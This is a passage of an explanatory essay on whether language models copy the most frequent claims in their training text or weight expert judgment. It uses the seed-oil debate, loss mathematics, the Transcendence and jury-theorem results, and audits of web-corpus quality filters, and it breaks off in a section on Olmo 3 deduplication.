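# Whose opinion a language model copies: the frequency of claims in training text versus the weight of expert judgment

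## Background: prediction, sources and disagreement

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by collecting a very large body of writing, called the corpus, and adjusting the program until it predicts the next word well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The corpus includes research papers, encyclopedias, newspapers, blogs and forum threads, whose authors disagree on many subjects. Yet a chatbot usually gives a single answer to a question. It may be the answer that most people repeat, the answer that the best-informed people give, or a different one.

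### Next-token prediction

Models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K. For any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example of "The quick brown fox", after which a good model puts a high probability on "jumps" and, one step later, on "over".

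Training compares those probabilities with the token the author actually wrote. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "jumps" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across the corpus. *RLP* (2025), which proposes an addition to this training objective, traces it to work by Shannon in 1951 and by Bengio and colleagues in 2003, and describes it as still standard.

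The training loss depends on how much probability the model gives to each token in the text, not on whether the text is true. If the corpus contains the sentence "Seed oils cause inflammation", the loss at the last word is lower the more probability the model gave to "inflammation", even if the claim is false. The same rule applies to a careful sentence from a medical journal. Kalai and colleagues describe the outcome as an approximation of the distribution of the training text, which an ideal model would match exactly. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that once training has brought the loss close to its minimum, no neural network below a certain size can distinguish the model's output from the training text over a stretch of fixed length. Output that resembles the corpus this closely will also contain similar mistakes. Kalai and colleagues describe errors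 copied from the corpus as "garbage in, garbage out".

Truth matters indirectly in training, because a program that predicts writers well has to be right where they are mostly right. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution of 347 × 28, which a model can continue reliably only if it has learned to multiply. The training objective rewards truth to the extent that the people who wrote the corpus were truthful. This leaves open what happens when those people disagree.

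This first phase, pre-training, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained as an assistant. In a second phase, post-training, developers use sample dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. One method, supervised fine-tuning, applies the same next-token objective to chosen examples. Other methods instead reward replies that people or other programs rate highly. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces certain copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A finished chatbot's answer therefore reflects both the training text and the preferences of the developer's raters, and readers cannot tell from the answer alone how much each contributed.

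### One question, four kinds of writer

People ask whether seed oils are bad for them. These are cooking oils such as canola, soybean, sunflower and corn oil, and many are rich in linoleic acid, an omega-6 fatty acid.

Specialists have a fairly settled answer for patients who ask about seed oils. In *A Clinician's Guide for Trending Cardiovascular Nutritional Controversies in 2026*, Miller, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sort disputed foods into those with evidence of harm, those with too little evidence and those with evidence of benefit, and they put seed oils in the last group. They cite trials and long-term observational studies that link the oils to better cholesterol and less heart disease, with no sign of inflammation in human trials. But they advise against overheating the oils or heating them repeatedly.

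Popular-science writers and journalists mostly work by asking specialists. In ChemMatters' *Seed Oils*, researchers sort out what is right, wrong and unknown in popular claims. *Seed-oil-free foods are now a $1 billion business* (Lake, 2026) quotes scientists who see no harm in the oils, but also the founder of a body that certifies products as seed-oil-free, who worries about by-products of heating. Other journalism is less careful. Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, judged a Mail headline about seed oils and colon cancer misleading because the study behind it did not provide enough evidence for the claim.

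Pundits argue a position to an audience. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the US health secretary, has told Americans that seed oils are leaving them "unknowingly poisoned". ABC News' *RFK Jr. has promoted using beef tallow over seed oils* (2026) contrasts this remark with cardiologists' replies. Forum users argue from what they have read and what they eat. A typical poster might say that he now fries his eggs in ghee but does not know where the science stands.

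The specialist literature consists of specialists' papers, reviews, theses, monographs and technical reports. Popular sources are texts by journalists, popular-science writers, pundits and forum users, who write for the general public or as members of it.

### Counting claims

Claim frequency is how often a claim appears in the corpus, but the term is vague unless we specify the unit we are counting. An invented corpus might contain three answers to the seed-oil question. Sixty websites carry the same 800-token newspaper column, which calls the oils harmful. Ten 10,000-token reviews, each by six different authors, find them beneficial. Forty 100-token forum posts, by 25 users in total, say it is hard to tell.

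| Answer | Tokens | Documents | Texts after removing copies | Distinct authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 48,000 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Beneficial | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Hard to say | 4,000 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

The reviews have the most tokens. The column has the most documents, but once copies are removed it has the fewest, and the undecided forum users have the most. The reviews also have the most distinct authors, and the column has the fewest. The training loss is computed over tokens, including those in copies unless the developer removes the copies before training.

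The token counts also depend on a choice about what to count, because most of a long document is about something else. The review by Miller and colleagues covers seven kinds of food and states its conclusion on seed oils in two sentences. If we count only the passages that state an answer, at 50 tokens per document, the invented reviews shrink to 500 tokens, while the column has 3,000 and the forum posts have 2,000.

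A claim can also appear in a document whose author rejects it. The ABC News article and the Science Feedback page both quote Kennedy's phrase "unknowingly poisoned" and dispute it, but someone who counted documents by searching for the phrase would wrongly put both on the side that says seed oils are harmful. The same expert can appear in more than one document, including popular sources. Dariush Mozaffarian, a cardiologist at Tufts University, co-authored the review by Miller and colleagues and told ABC News that the case for seed oils is about as closed as any in nutrition.

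### Expert judgment and its proxies

Expert judgment here means what people trained in a field conclude after examining the evidence. Researchers can't look it up directly, so they have to choose a proxy when comparing a model with experts.

The systematic review is often the first choice. Reviewers decide in advance which studies qualify, collect all of them and summarise the results, sometimes pooling the numbers in a meta-analysis. Lake cites one from 2012 that covered 15 randomised trials and found virtually no evidence that extra linoleic acid raises markers of inflammation in healthy people. But reviews can disagree. According to *Linoleic Acid: A Nutritional Quandary*, three large meta-analyses by well-established groups reached conflicting results on whether linoleic acid slows the clogging of arteries. Single articles vary even more. *Linoleic Acid: A Narrative Review of the Effects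 of Increased Intake in the Standard American Diet* recommends butter and beef tallow as the healthier choices, though any crude filter would count this journal article as specialist literature. Even *Beneficial effects of linoleic acid on cardiometabolic health* acknowledges at the start that researchers disagree considerably about the best intake.

Consensus statements come from committees and professional societies. In 2017 the American Heart Association advised replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated vegetable oils, and reported that the swap had cut cardiovascular disease by about 30% in randomised trials. But a committee may fail to reach a conclusion, or make a recommendation that goes beyond its findings. The advisers on the 2025 US dietary guidelines could not say whether low-fat dairy is better for the heart than full-fat dairy, as Miller and colleagues report, yet they recommended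 limiting full-fat dairy because of its saturated fat. Someone scoring a model against "the expert view" on milk would have to choose between the finding and the recommendation. Experts may also have conflicts of interest. Petersen, Maki and colleagues (2024), in *Perspective on the health effects of unsaturated fatty acids*, list Soy Nutrition Institute Global among their affiliations, and soybeans are a major source of seed oil. This does not make their review wrong, but it is a reason not to assume a claim is reliable just because experts made it.

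The most convenient proxy when testing models is a reference answer. A specialist writes the correct reply to each question, and a grader compares the model's reply with it. This format suits questions that have one answer. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives partial credit. Specialists on full-fat dairy conclude that "the evidence is insufficient", so such a test would mark the best-informed reply as wrong unless it was the reference answer.

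### Errors that last

In some fields, people soon discover their mistakes. A wrong proof fails at a particular line, a faulty program crashes, and a trader with a bad theory of prices loses money. Developers can train a model against checks like these, whatever its corpus contains. In other fields, an error can circulate for decades. In 1945 a US government advisory board recommended about two litres of water a day for an average adult, counting the water in food. People came to repeat this as advice to drink eight glasses of plain water. *Water Researchers Do Not Have a Strategic Plan for Gathering Evidence* recounts that the confusion survived even after researchers pointed it out and CBS News carried the correction. People can't tell whether the advice is right by following it themselves, and the evidence for it is still unclear, according to *Outcomes in Randomized Clinical Trials Testing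 Changes in Daily Water Intake*, a systematic review. Researchers could at least run more trials on water intake. For many questions about history, politics or the distant future, no trial is possible, and a model has almost nothing to learn from except the written record. If that record repeats an error more often than it corrects it, whether the model learns the error depends largely on how training treats repetition.

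### Three candidate answers

The simplest possibility is that the model copies the claim that appears most often in its training text. Training fits the model to the corpus, including its imbalances, and *PretrainRL* (2026) identifies the unequal frequency of facts as a main cause of false statements by models. On this view, putting the newspaper column on another 600 websites would make "harmful" a more likely answer, whoever wrote the column.

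A second possibility is that the model copies whichever kind of author the prompt suggests. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines an encyclopedia with three types of author. A third believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles by these authors, without author labels, and trained a small language model on them. The model's own articles reproduced the three types rather than blending them, with about 31% fitting the first type, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas fixed that state at the average for the first type, the model produced that type's propositions 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that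 there is no reason to expect such a model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition, and that beliefs belong to the authors it imitates. Marks and colleagues extend this picture to chatbots, where post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The answer about seed oils would then depend on source cues, which are features such as a site name, a style or a spelling from which the model can infer who is writing.

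The remaining candidate is that the model learns to weigh sources by reliability. This would give the specialists some expert weight, meaning extra influence that comes from their competence and doesn't depend on how much they write. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, suggest that next-token training could teach this, because a Wikipedia article probably helps to predict more of the remaining corpus than a post on the message board 4chan does. They trained a model on statements that carried one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the second contradicted them. When the model was later trained on new statements, some with each tag, it learned more from those with the first. The difference was small,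 and the data were artificial. Reliability in this experiment also means agreement with the rest of the training data, which matches expertise only where that data is right.

Varying one factor at a time can distinguish these possibilities. If a model follows the most frequent claim, extra copies of a claim should change its answer, and a change of style should have little effect. If it follows cues in the prompt, it should answer the same question differently when the wording resembles a cardiology journal than when it resembles a fitness forum. If it follows reliable sources, it should give the specialists' answer even when they are outnumbered and the question is phrased casually. Early observations are mixed. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the fact that models trained on contradictory documents tend to prefer the correct answer, while *Information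 Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models shifted their answers more with a source's popularity than with its reliability. A model could also combine these behaviors, relying on frequency when sources look alike and on cues when they do not.

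## What the training objective predicts

We can narrow down these possibilities before running any experiments by calculating what a model would answer if its training loss were as low as possible.

### Why the loss is lowest at the corpus frequencies

Suppose the words "Seed oils are" occur 100 times in an invented corpus, and the next word is "harmful" 70 times and "healthy" 30 times. If a model gives "harmful" the probability q and "healthy" the rest, its average loss over the 100 cases, known as the cross-entropy, is

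−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A model that splits its probability evenly has a loss of 0.69, and one that overstates the majority view at 0.9 has a loss of 0.76. Even if the oils are healthy, a model that gives "healthy" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 1.64, the highest of the four.

The same holds for any number of possible next tokens. Let p be the frequency of each token in the corpus after a given stretch of text, and q the model's probability for it. The cross-entropy is the sum of two terms, −Σ p ln p, which doesn't depend on the model, and Σ p ln(p/q). Because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. A model that matches the frequencies at every step also matches the frequencies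 of whole sentences, and therefore of each claim, summed over all the ways of wording it.

These frequencies are conditional on the preceding text, so the usual ending of "Cardiologists have found that seed oils are" may differ from that of "Seed oils are".

### Splitting the answer by source

Every frequency in the corpus is a sum over the people who wrote it, so we can split the model's ideal answer by source:

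P(claim | prompt) = Σ over sources s of P(s | prompt) × P(claim | s, prompt)

P(s | prompt), the source weight, is the probability that a text which opens like the prompt comes from source s. P(claim | s, prompt) is how often that source goes on to make the claim. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the target of training in this form, with source weights that depend on the prompt. The formula is another way of counting the corpus, so any model that reaches the lowest loss will behave as if it had a list of sources, even if it contains no such list.

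Register, the style and vocabulary typical of a group of writers, affects the answer mainly through the source weights. A model at the lowest loss therefore has a different average opinion for each kind of prompt.

The difference can be large. Suppose a corpus holds 100 documents on a health question with two possible answers, one of which is a popular error.

| Source | Documents | Probability of repeating the error | Source weight, plain prompt | Source weight, technical prompt |
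|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 70 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| Forum | 25 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Specialist | 5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

A plain prompt doesn't indicate who is writing, so the source weights equal the shares of documents, and the predicted probability of the error is 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.715. With the same corpus and question, the technical prompt changes the weights and lowers the probability to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

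The cue has to be strong to do this. The odds of a specialist author over a popular one start at 5 to 70 and end at 60 to 30, a 28-fold change. By Bayes' rule, the wording of the technical prompt must be 28 times as common in specialist documents as in popular ones. A phrase like "dietary linoleic acid and LDL cholesterol" might be, but "are seed oils bad for you" won't be. Without a cue, specialists would need about 38% of the weight to bring the error below one half, if popular and forum documents kept their present proportions.

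Chatbots often adjust these probabilities before sampling. Developers can set a temperature, which sharpens or flattens them. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling. As the temperature approaches zero, the program becomes nearly certain to pick the most likely answer.

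| Probability of the error | Plain prompt | Technical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.715 | 0.36 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Likeliest answer only | 1 | 0 |

At temperature 1, a user who asks the plain question several times will sometimes get the right answer. If the model always returns its most likely answer, the user will never see the right one and can't tell that other answers together had more than a quarter of the probability.

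### Imitators that beat their teachers

Low temperature can also remove errors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when a model that only imitates people can outperform all of them. In their idealised setting, one member of a fixed group, chosen at random with equal probability, answers each question, and a reward function scores the answer. The model has unlimited data and can represent any function, so it learns the plain average of the members' answer probabilities. It "transcends" the group if its average reward is higher than the best member's.

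At temperature 1, the model can't beat the best member of the group, because its reward is the average of the members' rewards, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it. At low temperatures it can, and Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling beats the best member at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the most likely answer does. Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the one above, but under both, as temperature approaches zero, all the probability goes to the answer with the most support across the group. They therefore describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the people the model imitates, although it is strictly a plurality vote in which each person may split their vote among several answers.

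Suppose two people each give the right answer with probability 0.4, and otherwise one gives wrong answer A and the other gives wrong answer B. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.4 for the right answer and 0.3 for each wrong one. The most likely answer in the average is therefore the right one, even though each person is wrong more often than not. If both people gave A when they were wrong, A would have an average probability of 0.6 and would be the most likely answer instead.

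Zhang and colleagues prove that the vote works in two situations. In the first, a single person usually answers correctly but sometimes answers at random. In the second, each person is right in one field and guesses at random in the rest. Both proofs depend on the randomness, because it spreads the mistakes thinly over many answers.

In their main experiment, they trained three chess models on plain-text game records from the website Lichess, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models were not shown a board or told the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to different strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models reached ratings of around 1500, above any player in their training data. The 1500 model did not outperform the players it was trained on.

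Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimates, the low temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players blunder differently. They suspect that the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from were too alike, and they did find less variety in the moves of the stronger groups. With only three groups this is suggestive at best, though it fits the theory. Chess also suits voting better than subjects where thousands of people can pick up the same mistake from one newspaper column.

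Abreu and colleagues tested the same idea with facts. They simulated writers describing a network of facts about fictional people and places. Each writer had a fixed share of the facts right and random errors in place of the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the writers' paragraphs. With 100 writers who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, it did about as well as a single writer.

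### When a vote entrenches an error

The mathematics of such votes goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, whose 1785 jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two answers by majority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that the voters are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the chance that another is. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

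Shapley and Grofman (1984) point out in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* that the theorem also works in reverse. When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time. In the invented corpus, a popular document gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and a forum post with probability 0.4, so adding more documents of either kind would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

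Popular writers may be right about most health questions, but they tend to be wrong about the same ones. Voters can be correlated even if they never speak to each other, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Two journalists who read the same misleading press release will probably make the same mistake, and the 60 websites that carried one column in the earlier example amount to one voter counted 60 times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that allows for common causes, in which a very large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. If that evidence misleads people on one question in five, a million voters will get about a fifth of the questions wrong, each by a large majority.

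When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. List and Goodin showed that, in a large group of independent voters, it is enough for each voter to be more likely to choose the right answer than any single wrong one. This explains how Abreu and colleagues got good results from writers who were wrong about 80% of the facts, because the writers' mistakes were scattered. A false claim that people repeat consistently, called a coherent error, is much harder to outvote. If 20% of writers give the right answer and the other 80% are spread evenly over forty wrong ones, each wrong answer gets 2% and the right one wins. But if 30% of writers agree on one wrong answer, that answer beats the right one.

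Even with the technical prompt in the worked example, the error is less likely than the alternative only because the question has two answers. If the other 0.64 were split into 0.33 for "beneficial" and 0.31 for "hard to say", the error, at 0.36, would be the most likely single answer. This can happen when careful writers differ over how much to hedge while careless writers make the same claim.

### Counting text and weighing competence

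When some voters know more than others, giving everyone an equal vote is usually not the best rule. Shapley and Grofman consider five independent people who are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the two best members alone is right 90% of the time, while a simple majority of all five is right only 87.7% of the time. But if the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break ties, the group is right 92.7% of the time. With independent voters and two answers that are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives each person a weight proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the person is right. Someone who is right with probability 0.9 gets about five times the weight of someone at 0.6, and someone at 0.5 gets no weight.

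The same idea applies to probabilities instead of votes. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes the linear pool, in which the group's probability for a claim is an average of the members' probabilities, with weights that may be equal or reflect competence. The split by source is also a weighted average, but its weights come from the amount of text that resembles the prompt. Training therefore pushes the model toward a frequency-weighted pool, in which someone who publishes ten times as much of that text gets ten times the weight. Dietrich and List distinguish between choosing a pool because it represents everyone fairly and choosing it because it tracks the truth. Weighting people by their output achieves either goal only by luck.

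A competence-weighted pool would not always favor the specialists' answer. Suppose that, across many health questions, specialist papers are right 90% of the time and popular documents 60%. By Shapley and Grofman's formula, five specialist papers balance about 27 popular documents. The 70 popular documents in the invented corpus would outweigh them, and should if the 70 were independent. If most of the 70 repeat one press release, those copies together should count for little more than a single document. The specialist papers may also share a source, such as one influential trial, in which case they should count for less than five separate votes. Weighting the documents well therefore requires knowing how often each source is right on questions of this kind and how much the sources copy from each other or rely on the same evidence.

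Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, survey ways to estimate competence. One is to look at a person's record of past predictions. Another, which Roger Cooke developed, is to quiz experts on questions in their field whose answers they do not know in advance, and to weight them by their scores. They report that when independent, unbiased people make numerical estimates, a weighted average beats a plain one even if the weights are imperfect, as long as the weights rank people correctly and are not more extreme than the ideal weights. But the record must come from the right field. They cite prominent climate change sceptics who had earned their standing as experts in other subjects.

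Both methods compare a person's answers with the truth, whereas the training loss compares the model's predictions with what someone wrote. The training text does contain some evidence about reliability, in corrections, retractions and reports of how a prediction turned out, and the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that a model can make some use of such patterns. Still, the loss does not reward the model for preferring the reliable source when answering. Even a model that could perfectly identify who is right would get its lowest loss on a fitness forum by predicting the forum's mistakes. The source weight is the probability that a given source wrote the text, and whether a claim is true does not change that probability.

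Volume could stand in for competence if people wrote mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues make this precise for two writers, a and b. For the model to beat both at temperature 1, the average over questions of

(reward of a − reward of b) × (source weight of a − source weight of b)

must be positive. In other words, each writer must tend to supply more of the text on the questions where he or she is better. Take an invented cardiologist and lawyer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. Averaged over equal numbers of questions from both fields, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model of the two is right 78% of the time. If each writes only 20% of it, the model is right 42% of the time, worse than either.

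In a matching experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided their fictional facts into 5,000 topics and gave each simulated writer 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough writers, the model got nearly everything right, and it did better when writers kept more closely to their own topics. At the strictest setting, a writer's chance of stating a fact equalled their accuracy on the topic, so writers who knew nothing about a topic never mentioned it, unlike in nutrition, where people write about the subject without knowing anything about it.

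### The objection from generalisation

The argument so far describes a model at the exact minimum of the loss. Real models have limited data and capacity, and they do more than keep a table of counts. Most long prompts never occur in the corpus, so there is no frequency to copy. Zhang and colleagues point out that in chess, a position after about move 15 has almost certainly never occurred before, so their models had to choose moves by similarity to other games. When the researchers mapped a model's internal states, they found information about which side was winning, which the training data never stated move by move.

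Generalisation could favour the truth. If a rule takes less room to store than a long list of separate facts, a model under pressure to compress may learn the rule and apply it where most writers went wrong. Abreu and colleagues use this kind of preference for simple solutions to explain how a model could answer questions that none of its sources could. In their test, the model had to combine a fact that one writer knew with a related fact that another knew, such as a person's country of birth and that country's currency. It answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. So the model did more than repeat its sources, though it mostly failed without the written step.

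But a simple rule can also be false. "Industrially processed foods are bad for you" is short and fits many foods, but it is wrong about canola oil if the cardiologists are right. A model may learn a false rule that people apply consistently as easily as a true one. Researchers can test this by training models on both.

The objection is also weaker for common questions. When thousands of people have asked and answered something in similar words, the model has plenty of examples from which to learn how often each answer appears, and departing from those frequencies raises its loss across thousands of examples. A rare question leaves more room for generalisation, and the theory does not firmly predict which answer the model will give. Only experiments can show how far generalisation moves a model's answers away from the frequencies in its training text.

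## How much of the training text specialists wrote

In the worked example, which used invented numbers, specialists wrote 5 of the 100 documents on a health question, and a popular error prevailed largely because the specialists' share was so small. Real corpora are too large for anyone to read, but researchers have used software to sort one, and several developers have published what theirs contain.

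### Sorting the web by format

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected copies of web pages since 2007. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) removed spam and duplicates from part of this archive, which left 200 billion tokens. They sorted each page by topic and, separately, by format, with 24 categories for each. The format depends on a page's style, purpose and origin, so a research paper about law counts as academic writing, not as a legal notice.

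Academic writing (papers, abstracts, theses and literature reviews) made up 2.7% of the tokens. Personal blogs made up 22.9%, more than any other format and more than eight times the share of academic writing. Product pages made up 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, comment sections (including discussion forums) 8.3%, and encyclopedia-like pages, labeled "knowledge articles", 3.6%.

Health pages of all formats made up 6.5% of the tokens, and Wettig and colleagues found that a page's topic reveals little about its format. If topic and format were independent, academic writing about health would be about 0.18% of the corpus, and personal health blogs about 1.5%. The first figure is probably too low, since academics write more about medicine than about topics such as fashion.

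The researchers wrote a definition of each category and asked Llama 3.1 405B, a large model made by Meta, to label 100,000 pages. Labelling the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so they trained a far smaller model to copy the labels, first on a million labels from a cheaper version of Llama and then on 80,000 from the large one. On test pages, the smaller model chose the same format as the large one 91.8% of the time overall, and 80.5% of the time in its worst category.

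Those figures are somewhat optimistic. They cover only the 79% of test pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, and they measure agreement with another model's labels, not with a human reader's. The large model itself gave a different label on about 3% of these pages when the researchers shuffled the options. Small errors also matter more for small categories. If the classifier mistook one blog token in a hundred for academic writing, that alone would add 0.2 percentage points to the 2.7%. The true share could well be 2% or 4%, but is very unlikely to be 20%.

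A bigger difficulty is that format is only a proxy for expertise. A cardiologist's blog counts as a personal blog, and a hospital's page about cholesterol would probably count as a knowledge article. A recorded lecture counts as an audio transcript, along with podcasts and film dialogue. Conversely, the journal article that recommends beef tallow over seed oils counts as academic writing. Together, knowledge articles and academic writing make up 6.3%, which is a generous estimate of the specialist writing in these two formats, because many encyclopedia contributors are amateurs. The audit also covers only web pages, and specialists have written far more than the open web contains. Papers that exist only as PDFs or behind a paywall hardly appear in the audit.

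### What the quality filters keep

After removing spam, most developers apply a quality filter, a program that scores web pages and keeps only those above a threshold. Wettig and colleagues applied two widely used filters to their 200 billion tokens and kept the 30 billion that each filter scored highest.

| Format | Before filtering | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
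| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

Both filters raise the share of academic writing, but the DCLM filter also raises the shares of blogs and comment sections. The text it keeps still has more than five tokens from personal blogs for each academic token, compared with fewer than two in the text kept by the FineWeb-Edu filter.

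Filtering reduces the amount of academic writing but raises its share of the text, because the filters remove a larger proportion of other formats. Academic writing came to about 5.4 billion tokens before filtering. The FineWeb-Edu filter keeps about 2.9 billion of these, and the DCLM filter about 1.5 billion. A developer who wanted the specialists' view on an obscure question might find that the filter had removed the only paper about it.

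The first filter comes from the company Hugging Face. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They then trained a small program to predict the ratings, ran it over 15 trillion tokens of web text, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens. The program's judgments of which pages deserved a 3 or more matched Llama's fairly well, with an F1 score of 82% (a measure that falls when a filter lets in bad pages or misses good ones).

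Penedo and colleagues worried that Llama would favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, so they instructed it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. Academic writing still more than tripled its share in the audit, perhaps because technical pages look educational compared with product pages, even when judged for school-level knowledge. But the filter's designers were looking for good teaching material, and a clear school-level page can repeat an old mistake that a dense review article has corrected.

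In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built the DCLM filter, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it with random web pages as examples of bad text. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by the model GPT-4, and from highly voted posts in "Explain Like I'm Five", a section of Reddit where users ask for simple explanations. The filter keeps the 10% of pages that most resemble the good examples, which helps explain why comment sections do well.

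Li and colleagues chose these examples because they produced a higher-scoring model than the alternatives. They trained a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers on the text each candidate filter kept, then tested it on 22 standard tasks, with scores rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 41.0 when the filter's examples of good text came from Reddit and GPT-4, 37.5 when they came from a mixture like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3, and 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia.

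Reddit votes also helped shape that older mixture. Penedo and colleagues recount that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, then used those pages, along with Wikipedia and books, to train the filter for GPT-3's data. Reddit users have therefore helped decide what counts as good text since 2019. Their votes may partly reflect accuracy, but people also vote for answers that are funny, short or agreeable.

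Neither filter checks whether a page is true. Wettig and colleagues note that "quality" in this field usually means whatever raises test scores, and that different tests favour different text. They also crudely imitated each filter by matching its mix of topics and formats but choosing pages at random within them. For FineWeb-Edu, this reproduced 84% of the average gain in test scores, so most of that filter's benefit seems to come from selecting certain kinds of page rather than the better pages of each kind. For the DCLM filter, it reproduced only 35%. The rest of that filter's advantage could come from many features the audit did not measure, such as better spelling or fewer factual errors.

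Filtering training text for educational content changes the model in the direction that the theory of the loss predicts. Penedo and colleagues trained one model on their web text before the educational filter and another on FineWeb-Edu, the text that passed it. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, while the other was generally better at predicting posts from Reddit, 4chan and Twitter.

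### Dressing a page up as an encyclopedia

A filter that scores pages by their style could pass a weak page that imitates a strong one. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random web pages. They asked a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite each page in Wikipedia's style without changing the information, and scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

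The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. The averages from two similar classifiers made by the chip company Nvidia rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. About 6% of the pages (7% in the paper's abstract) went from below the FineWeb-Edu threshold to above it. When the researchers repeated the test with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the average rose in every area.

Some of this increase may be deserved. An orderly article is easier to learn from than a rambling page, and the rewriting model may have added or dropped information despite its instructions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz therefore had master's students rate 100 pages, three students to a page, by the same criteria as the original rater, a Llama model. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's, which suggests that the ratings used to train the classifier were already too generous.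 The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked pages on which rewriting made an unusually large difference.

The experiment matters for the seed-oil question because writers differ in style as well as in what they believe. A wellness company's claims, written in neutral, well-organised prose, are more likely to enter the corpus than a cardiologist's correct point in a chatty post. The company's page also reads like an encyclopedia, so a model may learn to associate the claims with the kind of author who writes one.

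### Removing copies and putting some back

Developers also decide how often each page appears. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has documented this unusually fully for its Olmo 3 models and has also released their training text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 38.7 billion web pages that had passed basic checks. They removed exact copies, which made up two-thirds of the pages, and then pages that differed from another only in details such as headers and footers. This left 9.8 billion pages.

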